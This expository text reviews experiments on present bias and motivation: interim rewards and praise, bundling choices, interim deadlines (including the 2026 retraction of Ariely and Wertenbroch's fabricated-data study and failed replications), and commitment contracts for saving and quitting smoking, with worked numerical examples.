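### Extra rewards around a wait

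Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017), in *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, used a similar task to test whether people wait less when rewards are plentiful. The idea is that people give up more by waiting when there is more to earn elsewhere. Fifty people who had fasted for four hours collected tokens on a screen. Each token was worth 1 cent at first and rose to 15 cents after an unpredictable delay. Five-minute blocks with evenly spread delays alternated with blocks in which a few delays were very long.

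Among the 48 people analyzed, the chance of giving up at any given moment was about three times as high in the blocks with a few very long delays (ratio 3.05, interval 2.89 to 3.22). People also earned slightly more per second in those blocks, and Fung and colleagues conclude that the higher rate of reward made them less persistent.

The rate of reward is probably not the main reason. People earned 1.62 cents a second in one kind of block and 1.52 in the other, a difference of only 7 per cent, but the best strategy was to give up after 2.13 seconds in one kind and never to give up in the other. The shopping-mall experiment is also evidence against the rate as the main reason, because people who faced a few very long waits earned less per minute and still gave up sooner. Fung and colleagues accept that people may have learned the pattern of delays, and they propose a test that changes the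 pattern while keeping the rate of reward the same.

In the middle blocks, they also gave 25 people a sweet, high-carbohydrate drink and 25 people water. The drinks had nothing to do with waiting. In blocks where waiting was the best strategy, those who had the sweet drink were 26 per cent more likely to give up at any given moment (interval 8 to 46 per cent). In the other blocks, they were 12 per cent more likely to do so (1 to 23 per cent).

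The analysis left out two people from the sweet-drink group because they never gave up during the drinking blocks, which makes that group look less patient than it was. Giving up sooner cost the sweet-drink group little money. When waiting was best, it earned 1.51 cents a second and the water group earned 1.53.

*Effects of intertrial reinforcers on self-control choice* (Mazur, 1994) reports a similar effect of extra food on pigeons. The birds chose between a small amount of food after a short delay and a larger amount after a longer one. Mazur adjusted the delay until a bird chose the two about equally often. When the birds could also get food at irregular times between choices, they shifted towards the smaller, sooner amount.

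A second experiment found that timing was part of the reason, because the extra food became available sooner after the small reward than after the large one. Mazur proposes that every reward following a choice adds to the value of that choice, but later rewards add less. If food delayed by D seconds is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.2D, two units after 5 seconds are worth 1 and six units after 20 seconds are worth 1.2, so the bird waits for the large meal. Two more units arriving 5 seconds after either meal would add 0.67 to the small option but only 0.33 to the large one. The totals would then be 1.67 and 1.53, so the bird would take the small meal.

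The birds' choices still shifted slightly when Mazur gave the extra food at the same times for both options. Simply adding the value of the extra food doesn't seem to predict this, since it should raise the value of both options equally. In a third experiment, extra food every 15 seconds on average shifted the birds' choices more than extra food every 90 seconds.

The sweet drink and the extra grain both added to what the subjects received, so neither experiment shows what happens when part of the larger reward comes early. Mazur's result is still a reason to be careful with perks, because a perk that people can get sooner by giving up rewards them for giving up.

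A signal partway through a wait can mark progress without adding any food. In *Choices between segmented and unsegmented schedules and the self-control paradigm*, Alessandri, Lattal and Fantino had pigeons choose between a wait divided by such a signal and an undivided one. In the undivided wait, the only signal comes immediately, when food is still far off. In the divided wait, a later signal marks a bigger step towards the food. Alessandri and colleagues compare this to choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later. If the comparison holds, impatience may affect choices between milestones in the same way it affects choices between rewards.

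### The same bonus at once or three days later

An early reward might also change how people feel about their work. Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach found that people who got a bonus immediately after a task were more interested in the task itself (intrinsic motivation) than people who got it later or not at all. The result is surprising because many earlier experiments had found that paying people for an activity makes them less interested in it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bonus on top of existing pay may not reduce interest this way, since people are already working for money.

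They also saw a rival explanation, that people who are about to receive money feel good and may mistake that feeling for enjoyment of the task. Liu and colleagues tested this with students at South China Normal University, who read extracts from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* and then rated their interest from 1 to 7. Everyone got the same basic payment. The bonus was 5 yuan in the first three studies and either 5 or 7 yuan in the last. The final column of the table gives the gap in standard deviations, partly calculated from the reported averages.

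| Study | People compared | When they rated their interest | Bonus promised at once | Bonus promised for later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58 | After the reading | 5.15 | 4.41 | 0.54 |
| Second | 58 | After another reading three days later | 5.18 | 4.41 | 0.54 |
| Third | 58 | After the reading, once the payment dates had been swapped | 5.56 | 4.78 | 0.54 |
| Third, continued | The same 58 | After another reading three days later | 5.56 | 4.74 | 0.61 |
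| Fourth | 144 | After the reading | 6.10 | 5.33 | 0.61 |

The first study also included 29 people with no bonus, whose ratings averaged 3.77. The study repeats Woolley and Fishbach's finding but can't rule out the rival explanation, because the people with the higher ratings were also the ones about to be paid.

The second study reverses that, because by the second reading one group had already received its bonus and was due nothing more, while the other was about to get 5 yuan. The group about to be paid scored 0.77 points lower, though it should have scored higher if imminent money inflates the ratings. The interval for the difference is 0.01 to 1.53, so it is only just significant.

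In the third study, the experimenters told the students after the first reading that the payment dates had changed. Those expecting the bonus immediately would now have to wait three days, and those expecting to wait would get it immediately. The students who had expected immediate payment while reading still reported more interest. The payment date students expected while reading seems to have mattered more than the new date they had been given by the time they rated their interest.

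The ratings three days later are weaker evidence than they look, because the students had already rated an extract from the same book on the same scale and some may have repeated their first rating. In the third study, the group originally promised prompt payment averaged 5.56 both times.

The last study tested whether discounting could explain the effect of prompt payment, since a bonus three days away might reduce interest merely because it seems smaller. In a separate survey, 97 students said on average that they would need 5.46 yuan in three days to match 5 yuan now, a loss of about 8 per cent from waiting. Raising the bonus by 40 per cent, from 5 yuan to 7, added 0.39 points to the ratings, which was not significant, while paying it at once added 0.77. An 8 per cent loss is therefore too small to explain the effect. Liu and colleagues allow that the prompt bonus may have worked by putting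 participants in a good mood, since they received it regardless of how well they read.

Of these experiments, the second study comes closest to testing an interim reward with a fixed total. One group received 5 yuan after the first of two readings, and the other received it after the second. In the three-step project, taking part of the reward early left less reason to finish. Here, the results cover all 58 students, so those who already had their money apparently came back for the second reading. But they had agreed to return to their own university for a short task, so few may have been tempted to skip it. The early bonus made the reading seem more interesting, but that doesn't show it would have kept anyone on a plan they wanted to quit.

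Earlier payment often comes with finishing earlier, so people who choose it may want to be done as well as to be paid. Jang, Urminsky and Goswami (2023), in *Impatient to Receive or Impatient to Achieve*, set the two dates separately and found that both affect people's choices. They mention a coffee shop where customers bought faster as they neared a free drink, though they could collect it only on their next visit. They also describe people who chose a smaller cheque immediately over a larger one in two weeks; after two weeks, 53.5 per cent of them still hadn't cashed it. In Liu and colleagues' first study, everyone finished the reading at the same point, so a wish to be done can't explain the gap there. In a real scheme, some of the effect that a sponsor credits to the payment might come from confirming that a stage is complete.

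### Dividing the task and praising each step

Garg and Schooler (2026), in *Breaking Procrastination Down*, tried to separate the effect of dividing a task from the effect of rewarding each part. They asked 238 American adults to name a 15-minute task, roughly, that they had been putting off, and then to do it. One group just worked. A second group first listed three to five smaller steps and did them one at a time, with no deadlines for the steps. A third group did the same and saw a message such as "You did it! Nice going!" after each step. Eight minutes in, everyone reported how actively they had been working and how much they wanted to continue.

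| | No steps (79 people) | Steps (82 people) | Steps and praise (77 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How actively they were working | 6.43 | 8.01 | 8.38 |
| How much they wanted to continue | 4.27 | 6.49 | 7.43 |
| Finished within 15 minutes | 91.1% | 95.1% | 92.2% |

Dividing the task into steps was associated with much more activity, a difference of 1.22 standard deviations. Adding praise raised activity by a further 0.28, which could be chance, and raised the wish to continue by 0.43, which was statistically significant. Garg and Schooler conclude that steps help people start and that praise helps them persist by making effort feel more rewarding.

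The finishing rates don't support this, since they hardly differ between the groups. But so many people finished that the study had little chance of showing an effect. The essay experiment with computed points had a similar problem, because nearly everyone who completed one assignment completed them all. The desire to continue at the eight-minute mark was not significantly stronger among people who finished, but only 17 people failed to finish.

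The groups may also have differed from the start, because Garg and Schooler did not assign people at random. They listed the three versions under the same description, and each person picked one. They then excluded 60 people who did not complete the study, which could bias research on persistence because some of them may have given up. They excluded another 67 for reporting less than 10 or more than 20 minutes of work, but including them did not change the pattern.

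Everyone who listed steps had first read instructions to remember the satisfaction of crossing items off a list, so the comparison between steps and no steps can't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of those instructions. The comparison between steps with and without praise avoids this problem, but it still relies on self-reports. Those reports are puzzling because the groups that reported working more actively did not report putting in more effort.

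The praise in Garg and Schooler's study was an extra reward, even though it was free, so the study doesn't test the effect of changing when a reward is given either. To test that, they would have had to praise one group at each step and give another group the same amount of praise at the end.

Marissa Sharif and Woolley found that people can persist longer when they must first do some unrewarded work to unlock a reward for each later step than when every step is rewarded from the start. Unless the later rewards are larger, people earn less for the same work, so this schedule changes the total reward as well as its timing. The result is also hard to explain with the models of present bias. Once people have unlocked the rewards, each further step earns the same reward it would have earned anyway, so something else, perhaps the satisfaction of having earned access, must keep them going.

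A version with a fixed total reward would be riskier. Suppose a task has four steps that each take effort of 4, and the sponsor pays 5 on the spot for each. The reward for every step then exceeds the effort by 1, and everyone continues. If the sponsor instead pays nothing for the first two steps and 10 for each of the others, the first step is worth −4 + β(−4 + 6 + 6) = −4 + 8β, and anyone with β below 0.5 refuses to start. For those who reach the third step, the reward exceeds the effort by 6 instead of 1, so an unexpectedly hard step is less likely to stop them. Unlocking may therefore suit people who start easily and give up late.

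### Choosing a whole series at once

In bundling, a person decides on several rewards together, while each reward keeps its original size and date. The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that this is how people ordinarily resist temptation.

Suppose a woman with β = 0.5 can take 60 today or 100 tomorrow, and will face the same choice next week and the week after. If she considers only today's choice, she takes the 60, as in the first example of present bias. If she chooses for all three weeks at once, taking the smaller rewards is worth 60 + 0.5 × (60 + 60) = 120 and waiting each time is worth 0.5 × 300 = 150, so she waits. Only the first small reward is immediate, and the other two are discounted by β just as the larger rewards are.

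This works easily if the single decision binds her. If she can choose again next week, a better option is to take the 60 today and start waiting next week, which is worth 60 + 0.5 × 200 = 160. A naive person expects to be patient next week whatever she does now, so she makes the exception, and next week she makes it again. In Ainslie's account, she avoids this by treating today's choice as a test case. If she gives in now, she expects to give in later too, so the real alternatives are once more 120 and 150.

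The animal experiments use the binding version, in which one choice commits the animal to a series of rewards. In *Building blocks of self-control* (Ainslie and Monterosso, 2003), rats could press one lever for sugar solution at once or another for sugar solution after 3 seconds. The experimenters looked for the immediate amount that the rats liked as much as a standard delayed amount. Each press delivered the chosen reward once in one condition and three times in a row in the other. The rats tolerated the delay better when one press determined all three deliveries.

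There is less good evidence from people. In *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Cape Town, Schuhr objects that some earlier studies used imaginary money. In another study, the experimenters told people that their present choice was the best guide to all their later ones. This gave them the belief that bundling is supposed to depend on, and the experimenters had no grounds for saying it was true.

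A series of rewards is worth more than a single one, and people often seem more patient about larger sums, so a person might wait for a bundle only because it is big. Schuhr included control treatments to account for this in an experiment at Georgia State University, which used real payments spread over many months. The choices were consistent with bundling. This supports the arithmetic of deciding on several rewards together, but Ainslie's larger claim is about people who can still change their minds each week, and who hold out because they see a lapse today as a sign that they will lapse again.

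## Interim deadlines and a retracted study

Someone who chooses for several weeks at once gives up the chance to reconsider each week. A deadline on each part of a task instead removes the option to do that part later. For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence that such interim deadlines help was a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely, a behavioural scientist, and Klaus Wertenbroch. The journal *Psychological Science* retracted it in September 2026. Other experiments have found that many people want interim deadlines, but have not found that the deadlines help them finish.

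### What a deadline takes away

Suppose a man has to write a report by Friday evening. It takes 5 units of effort on a quiet day and 12 on a busy one. Each day has a three in four chance of being quiet, and he finds out that morning which it is. The reward is 15 and comes the following week. He is naive and has β = 0.5, so the reward seems worth 7.5 on either day.

If Thursday is quiet, writing the report that day is worth −5 + 7.5 = 2.5 to him. He expects to write it on Friday even if Friday is busy, so waiting seems worth 0.5 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 3), or about 4.1, and he waits. If Friday then turns out to be busy, writing is worth −12 + 7.5 = −4.5 and he gives up. With a Thursday deadline, he would have written the report on the quiet day.

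If Thursday is busy, the same deadline makes him give up at once, although he would otherwise have had a three in four chance of finishing on Friday. Overall, his chance of finishing is three in four with or without the deadline.

A woman with β = 1 finishes either way, but the deadline makes her worse off. Without it, she would write the report on Thursday if the day were quiet and wait if it were busy. With the deadline, she has to work even on a busy Thursday, for a net gain of 3, when waiting would have brought her 8.25 on average.

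Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, conclude that people without present bias never want an extra deadline, because it only removes the chance to wait for a better day to do the work. People who foresee their own bias may want one as a commitment device. Bisin and Hyndman add that a deadline leaves less time to correct mistakes, which hurts anyone who expected the work to go smoothly.

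A deadline can also stop work from piling up, as it did for the student who would otherwise have left both projects to the last week of the course. How strongly it binds depends on what happens when people miss it. A soft deadline carries a penalty for lateness, while missing a hard one ends any chance of earning the reward.

### What the 2002 paper reported

*Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) tested whether people would set themselves deadlines that carried a penalty, whether those deadlines helped, and whether people set them well. In the first of its two main studies, 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines and students in the other set their own, with a penalty of 1 per cent for each day late. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported higher final grades in the section with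 evenly spaced deadlines. In the other section, they reported higher grades for students who had spread their deadlines out.

In the second study, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts, each containing 100 errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day a text was late. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people with weekly deadlines corrected 136.1 errors on average, while those with a single deadline at the end corrected 71.1. People who set their own deadlines were in between.

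### Repeating the proofreading study

*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2026) found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. Hyndman and Bisin's April 2025 working paper gives the detailed figures. They rebuilt the proofreading study from its published description because neither original author had the instructions when asked for them in 2014.

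Hyndman and Bisin recruited 124 people at a large public university in the United States and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had a single deadline after three weeks, another had evenly spaced deadlines, one for each text, and the third could set its own. Participants earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost $2 for each day a text was late, double the 2002 rates. Everyone also got $5 at the start, and another $5 was held back to cover late penalties so that nobody could owe money.

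For each text, about nine in ten of the people who could set their own deadline did so. On average, these deadlines fell 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the end. People with imposed deadlines submitted 52 per cent of their texts, the highest rate of the three groups, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Only about 50 of the 124 people submitted all three texts, whereas the 2002 paper implied that everyone had.

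The groups also did about equally well on the three measures from the original study. The standard test compares the differences between groups with the differences within them, and its result, F, must be at least 3.07 to count as significant here.

| Measure | F, everyone | F, people who submitted all three texts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Days late | 0.35 | 1.11 |
| Payment | 0.22 | 1.10 |

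An almost identical experiment that Hyndman and Bisin ran in 2024, with 120 people, gave the same result.

Deadlines might still help or harm a little. Hyndman and Bisin chose their sample size to detect differences as large as those in the 2002 data, which were enormous. With about 40 people in each group, they were likely to detect a difference between two groups only if it was at least about 0.6 standard deviations.

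### What the original files contained

In April 2006, Hyndman, then a graduate student, received three data files from Ariely's MIT email account. He and Bisin later passed them to Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who examine published research on their blog, Data Colada. The three analysed the proofreading file in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026). They quote a footnote in the replication, according to which Ariely had argued in 2024 that the files might not be the actual data. But the proofreading file reproduces all nine averages and all nine standard errors in the published figure.

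In this file, the groups with weekly deadlines and a single deadline differ by 2.5 standard deviations, more than the difference in height between men and women, which is about 1.8. Of the 20 people with a single deadline, 18 had a "twin" who found the same number of errors in each of the three texts. The twins' ID numbers were always ten apart, and the other two groups had no twins.

Simonsohn and colleagues also compared the file with the replication data on simple relationships that should hold whatever deadlines people face.

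| Check | Original file | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors found in different texts | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between minutes reported for different texts | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Correlations among five ratings, such as liking and interest | −0.29 to 0.18 | 0.63 to 0.92 |
| Reported minutes that were round numbers | 11.7% | 85% |

The original file lacks two patterns expected in real data. People who are good at finding errors in one text should be good at finding them in the next, and people estimating how long a job took usually say 20 or 30 minutes rather than 17 or 32. Simonsohn and colleagues conclude that someone severely tampered with the data or fabricated them.

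*Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2026) examines the course grades. In the section with evenly spaced deadlines, every final grade was the average of five components, with participation counted as 100 for everyone. The same rule gave the exact grade for 36 of the 49 students who set their own deadlines and had complete component grades. The other 13 grades differed from the calculated ones by whole numbers, from 20 points lower to 10 points higher. Twelve of these 13 changes favoured the reported finding that students did better if they spread their deadlines out, yet the section's average stayed at 85.76.

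The finding no longer holds when the 13 grades are recalculated. Students who chose to spread their deadlines averaged 84.91, significantly below the average of 88.76 in the section with imposed deadlines.

An earlier version of the paper from 2001 did not include the finding, and the statistical test in that version matches the recalculated grades. The journal's reviews, which Wertenbroch had kept, show that a reviewer then asked for this kind of analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues infer that someone changed the grades after the first submission to answer the reviewer.

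The higher average in the section with imposed deadlines does not depend on the 13 changes. But the two sections of the course could have differed for many other reasons. Bisin and Hyndman had also noted in 2020 that the files showed no significant gain on the three papers, only in the final grades.

### The authors' responses and the retraction

In a written response, Wertenbroch called the evidence of tampering convincing and said much or all of the data were false. He said he had helped develop the idea and revise the manuscript but had never had the data behind the published studies. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged "serious anomalies" and said neither his records nor his memory was enough to answer the questions about them.

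Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that Wertenbroch asked for the retraction on 23 July 2026, three days after Simonsohn and colleagues shared their analyses. In a video on 31 August, Ariely said that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how this had happened. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September. Its editor, Simine Vazire, told Retraction Watch that the failed replication alone would not have been grounds for retraction or an investigation.

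According to Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*, both authors agreed to the retraction. The journal said in its notice that it could not confirm that the data were authentic and complete. The notice does not establish whether anyone altered the data, or who. Simonsohn and colleagues claim that the data were tampered with, but do not name the person they think responsible.

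### When a missed deadline ends the chance to earn

Long before the retraction, two experiments with harsher deadlines had cast doubt on the 2002 result. In Bisin and Hyndman's experiment, 197 students at New York University had two weeks to alphabetize three lists of 150 or 200 words. Each correct list earned $15. Students learned when a list contained a mistake, but not where it was. If they missed the deadline for a list, they could no longer earn its $15, but they could still work on the next one.

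Students with only a final deadline completed 47.0 per cent of the lists. Those with evenly spaced deadlines completed 40.6 per cent, and those who could set their own completed 36.8 per cent. Only the difference between the final-deadline group and the group that could set its own deadlines was statistically significant. In a smaller version with a single list, students who could set a deadline did better, at 57.1 per cent against 45.6 per cent, but that difference was not significant.

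Bisin and Hyndman attribute the lower rates to when students started and how they misjudged the work. Before starting, students estimated their chance of finishing all three lists at 83 to 90 per cent on average, but only 30 to 38 per cent of each group finished the third. Many students with deadlines began shortly before one, made mistakes, and ran out of time to find them. Students who began a few hours before a deadline had less than a 50 per cent chance of finishing the list, compared with at least 70 per cent for those who began a week or more ahead.

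Students who start late may differ from early starters in other ways, so these figures don't prove that starting earlier would have helped them. But the timing of completions fits the explanation. At the first two deadlines, the group with imposed deadlines had finished at least as many of the lists then due as the group without them. The group without imposed deadlines could keep working on those lists, and it eventually overtook the other group.

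Students who failed once also often abandoned the whole plan. Of those who gave up on the first list, 92 per cent submitted nothing for the second, whereas 80 per cent of those who finished the first also finished the second. An interim deadline can therefore cause people to abandon a plan by creating an early failure, even when the later rewards are still available.

Bisin and Hyndman also think that some students did not need the deadlines they set. They used survey answers to predict who would set one and treated those students as present-biased. With a single list, these students finished later than the others, but with three lists they did not, so they may have controlled themselves better than they expected. This interpretation relies on the assumption that wanting a deadline is a sign of present bias. But students who set deadlines also had more small assignments and spent more time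 socialising, so some may have been busier rather than present-biased.

### Seventy-five hours in the library

Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010), in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, used an even harsher penalty. They offered 74 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, $95 for spending 75 hours over five weeks studying in a monitored library room. About half could divide the hours as they liked. The rest had to reach 12 hours by the end of the first week, 24 by the end of the second, and so on. If they fell short in any week, they lost the whole $95.

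Twenty-two of the 36 students without weekly requirements finished (61.1 per cent), compared with 15 of the 38 with requirements (39.5 per cent). A gap this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time if the requirements made no difference, so the evidence of harm is suggestive but not strong. The published version, *Field and online experiments on self-control* (2011), also concludes that the interim deadlines lowered completion.

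Burger and colleagues mainly attribute the result to the loss of flexibility. Only 14 of the 36 students in the free group, or 38.9 per cent, would have met the weekly requirements, almost the same share as in the group that had to meet them. So eight of the 22 free-group students who finished had fallen behind at some point and caught up, which would have earned them nothing under the weekly rule.

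The requirements also seem to have discouraged students from starting. Nine of the 38 students who faced them never logged an hour, compared with two of the 36 who did not face them. Among those who started, 52 per cent of the students with requirements finished, compared with 65 per cent of those without.

On average, the deadlines had little delay to correct. Students who finished without weekly requirements studied for about 14 hours in the first week and 15 in the last. But individuals varied, and of all 37 students who finished, 11 did at least half their hours in the last two weeks and four did so in the first two.

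The table compares the three experiments. Hyndman and Bisin's working paper gives an exact completion rate only for imposed deadlines, which had the highest rate.

| Task | Cost of missing an interim deadline | Completed with only a final deadline | Completed with imposed deadlines | Completed with the option to set deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | $2 a day | Below 52% of texts | 52% of texts | Below 52% of texts |
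| Sorting words | The $15 for that list | 47.0% of lists | 40.6% of lists | 36.8% of lists |
| Studying | The whole $95 | 61.1% of people | 39.5% of people | Not offered |

Imposed deadlines did worse compared with a single final deadline as the penalty for missing an imposed deadline grew. This is only weak evidence that the size of the penalty matters, because the tasks also differed and most of the gaps could be due to chance. But the effect is plausible, since someone who falls ill for a few days loses a few dollars under the first scheme and everything under the last.

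### Wanting a deadline and gaining from one

Without the 2002 paper, several claims lose their support. The main one is that evenly spaced, imposed deadlines lead to better work than self-set deadlines or a single final one. Another is that self-set deadlines help, but less than they could because people space them badly. The word-sorting experiment is separate evidence that people set deadlines badly, but students there seem to have done worse with their self-set deadlines than they would have without them.

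The finding that people want such limits has separate support. Wertenbroch makes this distinction in his response, citing the replication for deadlines and other studies for savings accounts and contracts to quit smoking. About nine in ten people set a deadline for each text when missing it cost $2 a day. When missing it cost the full $15 for a list, between a third and 62 per cent set one for the first list, depending on the session.

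People seem to have wanted deadlines for more than the reminder. In a follow-up by Bisin and Hyndman, 31 of 39 students who could get daily reminders also set themselves a deadline, compared with 6 of 16 who couldn't. But high take-up can't show that a deadline works, since naive or overconfident people may accept one they later miss.

The retraction also doesn't affect the models in which deadlines help, because they never relied on the 2002 data. In those models, however, people know exactly how much effort each step will take, whereas the students sorting words often found that a list took longer than they had planned.

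A sponsor may still want to set interim deadlines if it needs some of the work early. Hyndman and Bisin conclude that such deadlines get people to finish parts of a task sooner, though without improving overall performance. This could help a supervisor who has to comment on one chapter before a student writes the next.

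## Commitment contracts and locked savings accounts

People who miss an interim deadline mostly lose money they had not yet earned. Many commitment contracts instead put a person's own money at risk, by locking it away or by taking some of it if the person falls short. Researchers have offered such contracts to savers, smokers, office workers and patients, all of whom could refuse. Some contracts raised savings or helped people stop smoking, but often at least half of those who signed did not keep to their plan.

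Because people can refuse, the average effect on everyone who gets an offer is smaller than the effect on those who accept it. If the offer changes nothing for people who refuse, the effect on those who accept is the average effect divided by the share who accept. For example, if 10 per cent accept and the average across everyone offered rises by 3 points, the rise among those who accepted is 30 points.

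### Savers, smokers and data-entry workers

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes a savings account, developed with a Philippine bank, that clients could lock until a date or balance they had chosen. Of the 710 existing or former clients offered the account, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened one. After a year, the offer had raised average savings across all 710 by 81 per cent. If it had no effect on those who declined, the effect on those who accepted was about three and a half times as large.

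A few successful savers produced much of that average. The lock restricted withdrawals but didn't make people deposit money. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018), a later study from the same country, notes that half of the people who opened the account never made another deposit. Of the 62 who locked their money until they reached a target amount, only six reached it within the year.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered Philippine smokers a contract called CARES. The 11 per cent who accepted paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. They got their money back if they passed and lost it to charity if they failed. Smokers offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests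 at twelve months, when the deposit was no longer at stake.

Dividing the 3-point effect by the 11 per cent who signed gives an increase of about 27 points in the signers' pass rate. By John's figures, 34 per cent of signers passed, so only about 7 per cent would have passed without the contract. Those who failed forfeited 277 pesos on average. Out of 100 smokers offered the contract, 11 signed, and of those about 4 passed (3 of them because of the contract) and 7 lost their deposits. These figures are rough because the 3-point effect is rounded. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

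The work contract that Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan tested in *Self-Control at Work* had a much better record. For a year, they studied full-time data-entry workers at an Indian firm, the same workers whose output rose as payday approached. J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India* gives the sample as 102 employees. Workers could choose a target for the day. They earned their usual piece rate if they met it and half that rate if they missed it, so the contract could only lower their pay.

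Suppose a worker would earn 100 rupees for meeting her target but stops after nine-tenths of the work. Under ordinary pay she earns 90 rupees, so finishing would add 10. Under the contract she earns only 45, so finishing would add 55.

Workers chose such contracts 36 per cent of the time. Kaur and colleagues estimate that using one raised output as much as an 18 per cent increase in the rate of pay would. Offering the contract raised output by about 2 per cent on average, which implies a gain of about 6 per cent when workers used it.

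Almost no workers lost money. According to John, they met 97.4 per cent of their targets, which they had set conservatively, and the researchers had set a large penalty. The workers also had to predict only one day's work and could choose again the next morning, whereas savers had to predict months of behaviour.

### Savings contracts that most people broke

A lock doesn't make anyone deposit, so John tested a contract that did. In two towns in the southern Philippines, surveyors going door to door found 913 people with a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. Marketers from a rural bank then helped people draw up a savings plan and gave them an ordinary account containing 100 pesos (about $2.40). The median plan was to save 2,400 pesos, slightly more than a week's household income, in weekly instalments of 150 pesos.

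At the end of the visit, a random half of the sample could choose to make the plan binding. If someone who did so fell three instalments behind, the bank would close the account, give a penalty to charity and return the rest. Savers chose the penalty when they signed, but it had to be at least 150 pesos, or 250 for larger goals. The opening deposit had to cover this minimum so that the bank could always collect it. Another quarter was offered a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the remaining quarter got neither offer.

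| | Instalment contract | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up | 27% | 42% |
| Extra savings at the bank, average for everyone offered | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Implied effect on those who accepted | About 1,600 pesos | About 350 pesos |
| Kept going after accepting | 45% completed the plan | 21% made another deposit |

The group with neither offer saved 27 pesos on average, and both offers raised the average above that. Requiring deposits raised savings about three times as much as locking the savings did, even though fewer people accepted the deposit requirement.

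But 55 per cent of the people with an instalment contract defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came straight after the opening deposit, so most of the people who defaulted had saved almost nothing before they paid. The average of 429 pesos in extra savings doesn't offset these losses, because people already had that money and would otherwise have spent it on something else.

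The locked account had a less visible cost. Of those who opened one, 45 per cent locked their money until they reached a target amount. If they stopped depositing before then, they couldn't get their opening balance back, and after two years the bank would start charging fees that could use it up.

John gives several reasons to doubt that bad luck, such as falling ill or losing work after signing, explains most of these defaults. Bad luck would strike at different times and leave many people with half-finished plans, but most either stopped at once or completed every instalment. People could also fall two instalments behind without penalty, and nobody used the contract's penalty waiver for medical emergencies, deaths in the family or natural disasters.

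The bank collected the opening deposit a week after people signed, and 45 of the 159 who had signed an instalment contract never paid it. They backed out without penalty and aren't counted in the 27 per cent. If the bank had taken the deposit at signing, there would probably have been higher take-up and more defaults.

### How a penalty can be too small

John's main explanation is partial sophistication, meaning that people underestimate their present bias and choose a penalty that is too small, like the student who thought a penalty of 8 would make her write her essay. This can be worse than not knowing about the bias at all. Suppose three women, all with β = 0.5, each plan to save 1,000 pesos next month for something that will be worth 1,200 to them the month after. When the time comes, saving will feel worth −1,000 + 0.5 × 1,200 = −400, so none of them will save unless the penalty for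 failing is at least 400.

Each woman also has a 40 per cent chance of losing her income next month. If that happens, she can't save, and she must pay whatever penalty she has agreed to.

When the women decide, the saving and the penalty are both in the future. A woman who expects the penalty to make her save sees a 60 per cent chance of gaining 200, worth 120 on average, and a 40 per cent chance of paying the penalty. The women differ only in the β they expect to have next month.

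| β she expects | Penalty she thinks she needs | Gain she expects from signing | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 400 | 120 − 160 = −40 | Refuses | Saves nothing, loses nothing |
| 0.75 (partially sophisticated) | 100 | 120 − 40 = 80 | Signs | Saves nothing, loses 100 |
| 1 (naive) | None | Negative, since she expects to save anyway | Refuses | Saves nothing, loses nothing |

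The partially sophisticated woman loses 100 pesos whether or not she keeps her income. The sophisticated woman refuses the contract because her income is so uncertain that a penalty large enough to make her save is too risky. If her chance of losing her income were only 10 per cent, she would expect to gain 180 − 40 = 140 pesos, so she would sign a contract with a 400-peso penalty and save.

A small mistake about β can cost more than a big one. At the 10 per cent risk, a woman who expects a β of 0.52 thinks she needs a penalty of 376 pesos. She signs for that amount, finds next month that it is 24 pesos too low, and loses the 376. A higher penalty would have prevented the default. John argues that people who know they are unsure of their β should either refuse the contract or choose a high penalty, and should rarely default. In the trial, 80 per cent of those who signed chose the lowest penalty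 the bank allowed.

A higher minimum penalty protects people only if it is high enough to make them save or refuse the contract. At the 40 per cent risk, with a minimum of 250, the partially sophisticated woman would still expect to gain 120 − 0.4 × 250 = 20. She would sign, fail to save and lose 250 instead of 100. A minimum of 350 would make her refuse.

To test this explanation, John measured how much temptation people expected. Surveyors asked them to imagine winning ten free restaurant evenings to use over two years, then asked how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. Among people whose choices about money showed present bias, those with a bigger gap between the two answers were less likely to sign. Those who did sign chose higher penalties and defaulted less, as the theory predicts.

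The high default rate is well established, but its cause is less certain. Only about 17 per cent of the sample showed present bias in the money choices. If the 114 people with instalment contracts were typical, only about 20 of them showed it, and the findings on penalties and defaults depend on those few. Choices about money are also a poor guide to present bias, as the walking trial in India showed. Some people could have signed because they were too optimistic about their income or were persuaded by marketing.

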